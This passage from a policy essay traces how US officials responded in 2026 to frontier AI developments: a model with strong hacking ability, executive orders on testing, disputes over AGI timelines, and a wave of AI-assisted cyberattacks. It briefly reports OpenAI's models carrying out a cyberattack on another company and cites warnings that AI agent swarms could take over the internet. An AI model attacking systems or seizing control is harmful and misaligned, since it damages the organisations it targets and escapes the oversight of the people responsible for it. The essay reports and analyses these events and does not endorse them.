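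They are right about the administration's attitude to regulation, which the order restates in its first sentence. But three of those companies signed their testing agreements a month after Mythos appeared, so some of the "existing practice" was part of the response. The change also looks larger when compared with the March framework than with the ideas of early May. That framework said only that agencies should have the "technical capacity" to understand frontier models. By June, agencies had 60 days to build a classified test, and the NSA's director was responsible for deciding which models were powerful enough to matter.

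The evidence that Mythos caused this change is much stronger than the evidence that GPT-5 caused any change in the preceding months. The bank meeting, the congressional letters and the order all concerned the ability that Anthropic had just demonstrated, and several of the people involved named the model as their reason. Vance had publicly held the opposite view. Officials did not cite GPT-5 as a reason for caring less about AGI in any comparable act after August 2025.

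Political pressure also contributed to the order. Voters were turning against AI and data centers before the midterm elections, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to make testing compulsory. This pressure might have led to some AI order without Mythos, but it does not explain why this one is about software flaws.

Senators Hassan, a Democrat, and Ernst, a Republican, had already written to Cairncross on December 2, 2025, with concerns about an AI-run cyberattack (Hassan and Ernst, 2025). Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had directed its AI against 30 organizations in September 2025, when people in Washington were still discussing what GPT-5's failure meant. In April 2026, by contrast, the danger extended to every bank and government office that uses ordinary software, and more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched.

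On June 26, Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its tests of frontier models (Budd, 2026). If the reports were true, the new approach would give officials with security clearances more information about new models while everyone else got less. Debates about whether AI progress had stalled would then depend even more on developers' claims and users' first impressions, which had been a poor guide to GPT-5.

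### Whether officials were worried about AGI

The June order doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It applies only to models with advanced cyber abilities, so it wouldn't cover an AI that could do most office work but was bad at hacking. Bessent told The Wall Street Journal that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over", but the "ultimate threat" he described was someone using AI to create a disease ten times worse than Covid, which a person can believe in without expecting AGI.

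The 35 House members did not mention AGI either. They wrote that agencies must be able to recognize important new abilities and respond quickly "regardless of how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance". They also looked beyond hacking and wanted the government to notice when models crossed new thresholds in AI research, including developing their own successors. This last ability matters most in theories of a rapid takeoff. The signers included Nathaniel Moran, who had asked about it at the June 2025 hearing; Raja Krishnamoorthi, who had been working on an AGI Safety Act; and Pat Harrigan, who proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" the next month. Some of them evidently thought about AGI, so they may have left the word out to attract more signatures.

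Senator Jim Banks also wrote to the administration on May 13, and said that Mythos was "only one example of a much broader challenge". In *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, Banks (2026) discussed cyberattacks and then AI that outperforms people at AI research, which he thought could lead to "rapid and self-reinforcing improvements". He wanted the United States to develop such AI before China. He also noted that companies were pursuing superintelligence and that nobody had settled whether people could control such systems.

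Banks gave no date for any of this, but he cannot have got the idea from Mythos, because he had raised it with Hegseth five weeks before the launch. He used the model as a new example of something he already believed, much as Sacks had used GPT-5. In May he also showed a new interest in compelling companies to share. He asked what would happen if a company decided, for financial or political reasons, not to share a model or important information with the government, and when the government should require it to. The order Trump signed three weeks later leaves both questions open.

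Officials who had cited GPT-5 as evidence against near-term AGI should, by the same reasoning, have treated Mythos as evidence for it. Sacks could answer that he had expected coding models to improve and that their hacking ability was a result of this. Krishnan's claim that the idea of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong" is harder to defend. GPT-5 had supposedly settled the question in August 2025, but Mythos alarmed his own colleagues within eight months. Mythos did not prove that AGI was near, because an AI can be superb at finding bugs and still need a great deal of supervision on other work. But it was a large and mostly unexpected advance, which people who inferred a plateau from GPT-5 should have thought unlikely.

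The government responded to Mythos without agreeing on any of this, partly because the danger could still be addressed after it appeared. Companies can repair software flaws once they know about them, and Anthropic had chosen to hold the model back while they did, though no law required it to. Waiting until a capability had been demonstrated would be riskier with an AI that could help design a disease or take over most of the research at an AI company, since there might be no comparable fix. Banks was asking the administration to prepare for such systems before anyone had built one. The June order lets the government see dangerous hacking tools early if their developers agree.

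## Which skeptical arguments still shaped policy in late 2026

AGI skeptics can influence what officials expect, what they talk about and what they decide, but changing one does not guarantee changing the others. An official may privately expect AGI by 2028 and never mention it in public, or talk about superintelligence every week and still oppose all regulation. In August 2025, Sacks and Krishnan tried to influence all three by arguing that AGI was not near, so Washington could stop worrying about it and concentrate on selling American technology. By the autumn of 2026, the White House still opposed new rules for AI developers, but it gave different reasons.

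### Jacob Coxon's warning and the "hoax"

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. *Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details* (2026), a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews reposted, quotes the warning and describes growing fear of AI among lawmakers. Because Coxon had worked at a leading developer, his statement is good evidence of what some developers believed, but much weaker evidence that they were right.

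In July, OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. On September 12, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. He cited the attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors, and worried that in six to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman agreed that slowing down would be worth the drawbacks, and asked for the government's help with international coordination.

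Trump answered on September 14 with a series of social media posts, quoted at length in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". He said there was a conspiracy against AI and data centers, that only China was happy about it, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) notes that Trump put the warnings in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments. The same day, Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference held by Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, and assured the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

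Trump was disputing the danger of AGI without forecasting when it would arrive, whereas Krishnan had disputed the timing. Someone who expected AGI next year could still call the fear of extinction a hoax if they thought people would easily control it.

Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic." *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Basu reports that Sacks and his co-hosts called the backlash a possible "psyop", or psychological manipulation campaign, and linked it to the midterm elections and to competition from open-source AI. People might plausibly time warnings around an election, but the July attack explains equally well why several people spoke up within a few weeks of each other.

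Trump's and Sacks's arguments also conflict. Trump asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If regulation would do that, the executives were arguing against their own interests, which normally makes a warning more believable. Sacks's argument assumed that the companies would gain from the alarm. Both can be right only if the rules would hurt smaller and open-source rivals more than Anthropic and OpenAI. That is possible, but it would depend on how Congress wrote the rules.

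Officials seem to have been less united in private. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) describes a split over whether to rein in AI, and its *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026) describes a debate about whether AI could destabilize the economy. Raw Story is a partisan site, and it took the second account from The New York Times. The articles are better evidence that officials disagreed than of who held which view.

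### What became of the claim that AGI was not near

In his August 2025 post, Sacks argued that no company was pulling ahead through self-improving AI and called AGI "overhyped". A year later he was questioning the motives of people who gave warnings and arguing that restraint would help China. Neither of these later arguments depends on when AGI will arrive. He appears to have neither repeated nor withdrawn the earlier claim.

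At the end of October 2026, Sacks came close to contradicting his 2025 view that rapid takeoff was a failed prediction of the "doomers". In *萨克斯称Anthropic控制AI节奏呼吁实为RSI不在场证明* (2026), a Chinese translation of a video clip that the blogger 历史的进城 posted on the news site Sina, he says that Anthropic was pursuing recursive self-improvement, the process that would drive a rapid takeoff, very fast. He describes it as the main project of a leading company. A translated clip is a weak source for his exact words, and working on self-improvement does not mean that it will succeed. Still, someone who thought AGI was a distant fantasy would be unlikely to make this complaint.

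In the same clip, Sacks predicted that Anthropic and the doomers would eventually fall out. He also called Amodei's essay an "alibi" that would let Anthropic say, if self-improvement went badly wrong, that it had wanted to slow down and nobody else had agreed. The alibi theory fits poorly with the idea of a manufactured panic, because a company has little use for an alibi unless it thinks a disaster is possible. Sacks may have been right that Anthropic never expected the world to agree to a slowdown, but if so, its fear was probably sincere.

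He had made both of his later arguments before Claude Mythos appeared, so he did not invent them to replace a forecast that the model had made look wrong. In November 2025 he attacked the motives of the "Doomer Industrial Complex," as Roytburg reported. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that he had helped build Trump's original AI policy on the idea that China, rather than catastrophic risk, was the overriding threat. The claim about AGI was an extra argument for that policy, so he could drop it without changing the policy.

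The China argument is more persuasive if AGI is near. If the United States paused frontier training for six months and China did not, the pause would matter little if AGI was 20 years away, but with AGI two years away, the United States might lose its lead just when it mattered most. Haste is also more dangerous when AGI is near, so this does not settle whether to pause. But an official who says that even a short slowdown would hand victory to China is assuming that the next few years matter a great deal, which is close to what believers in an AGI race had said all along.

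Reporters disagreed about where Sacks stood. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) says that he "backed" Altman's and Amodei's warnings and the idea of slowing down, citing a post in which he told technology leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Given what he told CBS News that month, the post reads more like a dare. He was saying that companies were free to slow down but should not ask the government to make everyone else slow down too.

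Sacks had left his White House job in the spring, but he kept direct access to Trump and became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. His podcast co-host David Friedberg and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also sat on the council. Basu reports that another co-host, Chamath Palihapitiya, was being discussed as the next AI czar, and that Sacks had endorsed a midterm election campaign costing more than $100 million against candidates who wanted tougher AI rules. Sacks therefore still had a lot of influence over decisions, as he had shown when he helped shorten the review period in the June executive order. He was using that influence to oppose regulation, which no longer required persuading anyone that AGI was far off.

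### What the scholars of 2026 relied on

Scholars who opposed an AGI race in 2026 had also moved on from GPT-5. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, came closest to Horowitz and Kahn's position. In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, an interview recorded on June 24 and published by the Council, he discusses the "singularity delusion," the term he and Sebastian Elbaum had used in Foreign Affairs for the belief that a rapid takeoff will settle the race.

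Mallaby's objection is about adoption. A company that wants to use a brilliant model still needs data centers and electricity, and must decide whether customers have to consent to the use of their data and who is liable if something goes wrong. He does not believe AI will be intelligent enough to remove these obstacles by itself, because people will insist on supervising it. This is plausible for a bank or a hospital, but less convincing for the developer's own laboratory, where staff want to use the new model at once and do the AI research that matters most for self-improvement.

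Mallaby is too alarmed by what AI can already do to dismiss it easily as disappointing. He thinks Mythos could destabilize the whole internet, and that China, which he puts eight months behind, will probably release a similarly strong model that anyone can download. He would accept a smaller American lead over China in exchange for a joint effort to keep such models away from criminals and terrorists. He also wants a federal agency to run compulsory tests on frontier models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Sacks and Mallaby both reject the idea of a decisive sprint to AGI, but they disagree completely about regulation.

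Law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson attack the idea of a race more directly in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), which Lawfare published in May and which does not mention GPT-5. They repeat Horowitz and Kahn's point that AI competition has no finish line, and add that knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader's advances also help its rivals. Their best example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI revealed little about how it was built, but its release in September 2024 proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft, have given countries leads lasting decades, but they think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs.

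Self-improving AI is the main threat to Arbel and Tokson's argument, because it might let a leader pull far ahead before anyone could copy it. They answer that returns normally diminish, that chips and electricity would become the bottleneck, and that rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. But a rival only a few months behind could still be in serious trouble. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and METR's time horizon doubles every four months. The leader's AI can then handle tasks twice as long. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to one month for both sides, the same lead means tasks 16 times as long. The gap might close later, but the leader could use it first. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, largely with AI's help. That is far short of the speedup in this example, but it is some evidence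 against expecting progress to slow soon.

Arbel and Tokson also aren't confident that superintelligence is out of reach. They write that its strategic advantages could be enormous, but they oppose racing toward it because nobody knows how to make it safe, and they call the effort "a race toward a brick wall". Their safety argument would become more urgent if AGI turned out to be near.

The historian Niall Ferguson also wants to end the race, but he is not an AGI skeptic. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026), a Hoover Institution working paper dated June 2, he writes that the United States will probably reach AGI and superintelligence before China. He worries that a Chinese leader who expected to lose might strike first, most likely by taking control of the sea around Taiwan, where nearly all of the most advanced chips are made. Ferguson proposes an arms control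 agreement between the two countries, and another between AI companies to stop releasing ever stronger models to the public.

His evidence comes from Mythos and GPT-5.5, not from GPT-5's launch. He also fears a bubble. By his figures, a 10% return on $9 trillion of investment would require about $900 billion in annual profit, and perhaps $2.7 trillion in revenue. But he takes a crash and AGI seriously as separate dangers, which is more careful than using one as evidence against the other.

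### Forecasts that were decades apart

Experts still disagreed at the end of 2026 about when AGI would arrive. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. On November 25, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He called the figure provisional.

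Much of this gap comes from differences between the milestones. Legg defines minimal AGI as an AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can, a far lower bar than outperforming the best tenth of surgeons, diagnosticians, tax lawyers and workers in every other occupation. The date for the panel's standard also depends on the hardest occupation, because AI must pass in all of them. Suppose that by some year AI had a 99% chance of passing in each of 100 occupations, and these chances were independent. It would have only about a 37% chance of passing in all of them. AI could therefore transform the economy many years before it met the panel's standard.

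The forecasts' different milestones probably do not explain the whole gap between them. Someone who accepted both would have to believe that AI could reach ordinary human ability by 2028 and then need about two more decades to overtake top professionals. That is possible if the last few occupations are very hard for AI, but it would be a long delay after the progress of 2026. The panel also answered in April and May, before most of the year's advances.

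Others defined AGI differently. In *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), an interview published in August, OpenAI's chief futurist suggests that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognizing it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he agrees with skeptics that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He thinks it is naive to suppose that GPT-6 could automate all office work. The lawyer in the 2025 MIT study had complained about the same weakness, so people can agree on a model's flaws and still disagree by decades about how soon someone will fix them.

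Skepticism about AGI thus remained respectable among forecasters. An official who wanted to plan for AGI in the 2040s could cite the panel's medians, although half of the panel expected an earlier date. The officials who opposed regulation that autumn had little need for such figures because they were arguing about China and the motives of AI companies.

### The autumn cyberattacks and the new AI post

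Cyberattacks changed what officials talked about more than any forecast did. On September 22, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Trump was keeping that approach after a series of chaotic hacks by AI agents. But by then he had promised a new AI czar and an "AI force". He said they would look for "BAD" while relying on existing criminal and civil law.

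On September 29, Trump met AI executives at the White House and said afterward that several companies had signed a voluntary accord that included internal and external reviews of their work. On October 4, he gave the czar's job to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Clayton would lead a "Super Intelligence Force" whose members include Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

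The force's name is weak evidence that the White House expected superintelligence, because Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence". The choice of an intelligence chief, Clayton, to take charge of AI is more informative. Sacks had come to the job from venture capital, and DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Clayton had told CNBC in September that superintelligence was a "national security issue", but he had also rejected a pause, arguing that other countries would continue.

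CISA, the agency that defends civilian networks, had no visible role in the White House AI task force, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). Susie Wiles, who had coordinated AI policy among the agencies for eight months, also left her post as chief of staff. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the vacuum that followed.

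AI-assisted cyberattacks were increasing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and many of these breaches probably involved AI.

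These attacks fit parts of both sides' arguments. The British agency found that the attackers used familiar methods, but faster, more persistently and at a lower cost, and said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks. That is what Horowitz and Kahn would expect from a powerful but ordinary technology. But they had also expected AI to spread slowly, and criminals adopted it within months because they didn't need a legal department's approval. Mallaby's fear that dangerous abilities would spread through open models also looked better founded, although the agency did not say that the attackers had anything as strong as Mythos.

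In November, Clayton's task force discussed how to get companies in critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks, according to Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026). The law that supports sharing such information was due to expire in December. Later in November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated program that included modernizing federal computer systems. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

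The government mostly responded by strengthening possible targets and asking for more information, while developers' duties remained voluntary. It made at least one exception earlier in 2026, when it temporarily banned one of Anthropic's advanced models. In September, Trump boasted of having stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Mallaby complained that officials were making such decisions case by case and had left a similar OpenAI model alone. The administration called AI catastrophe a hoax but was willing to block a model that worried it, though not to set a general rule for when it would do so again.
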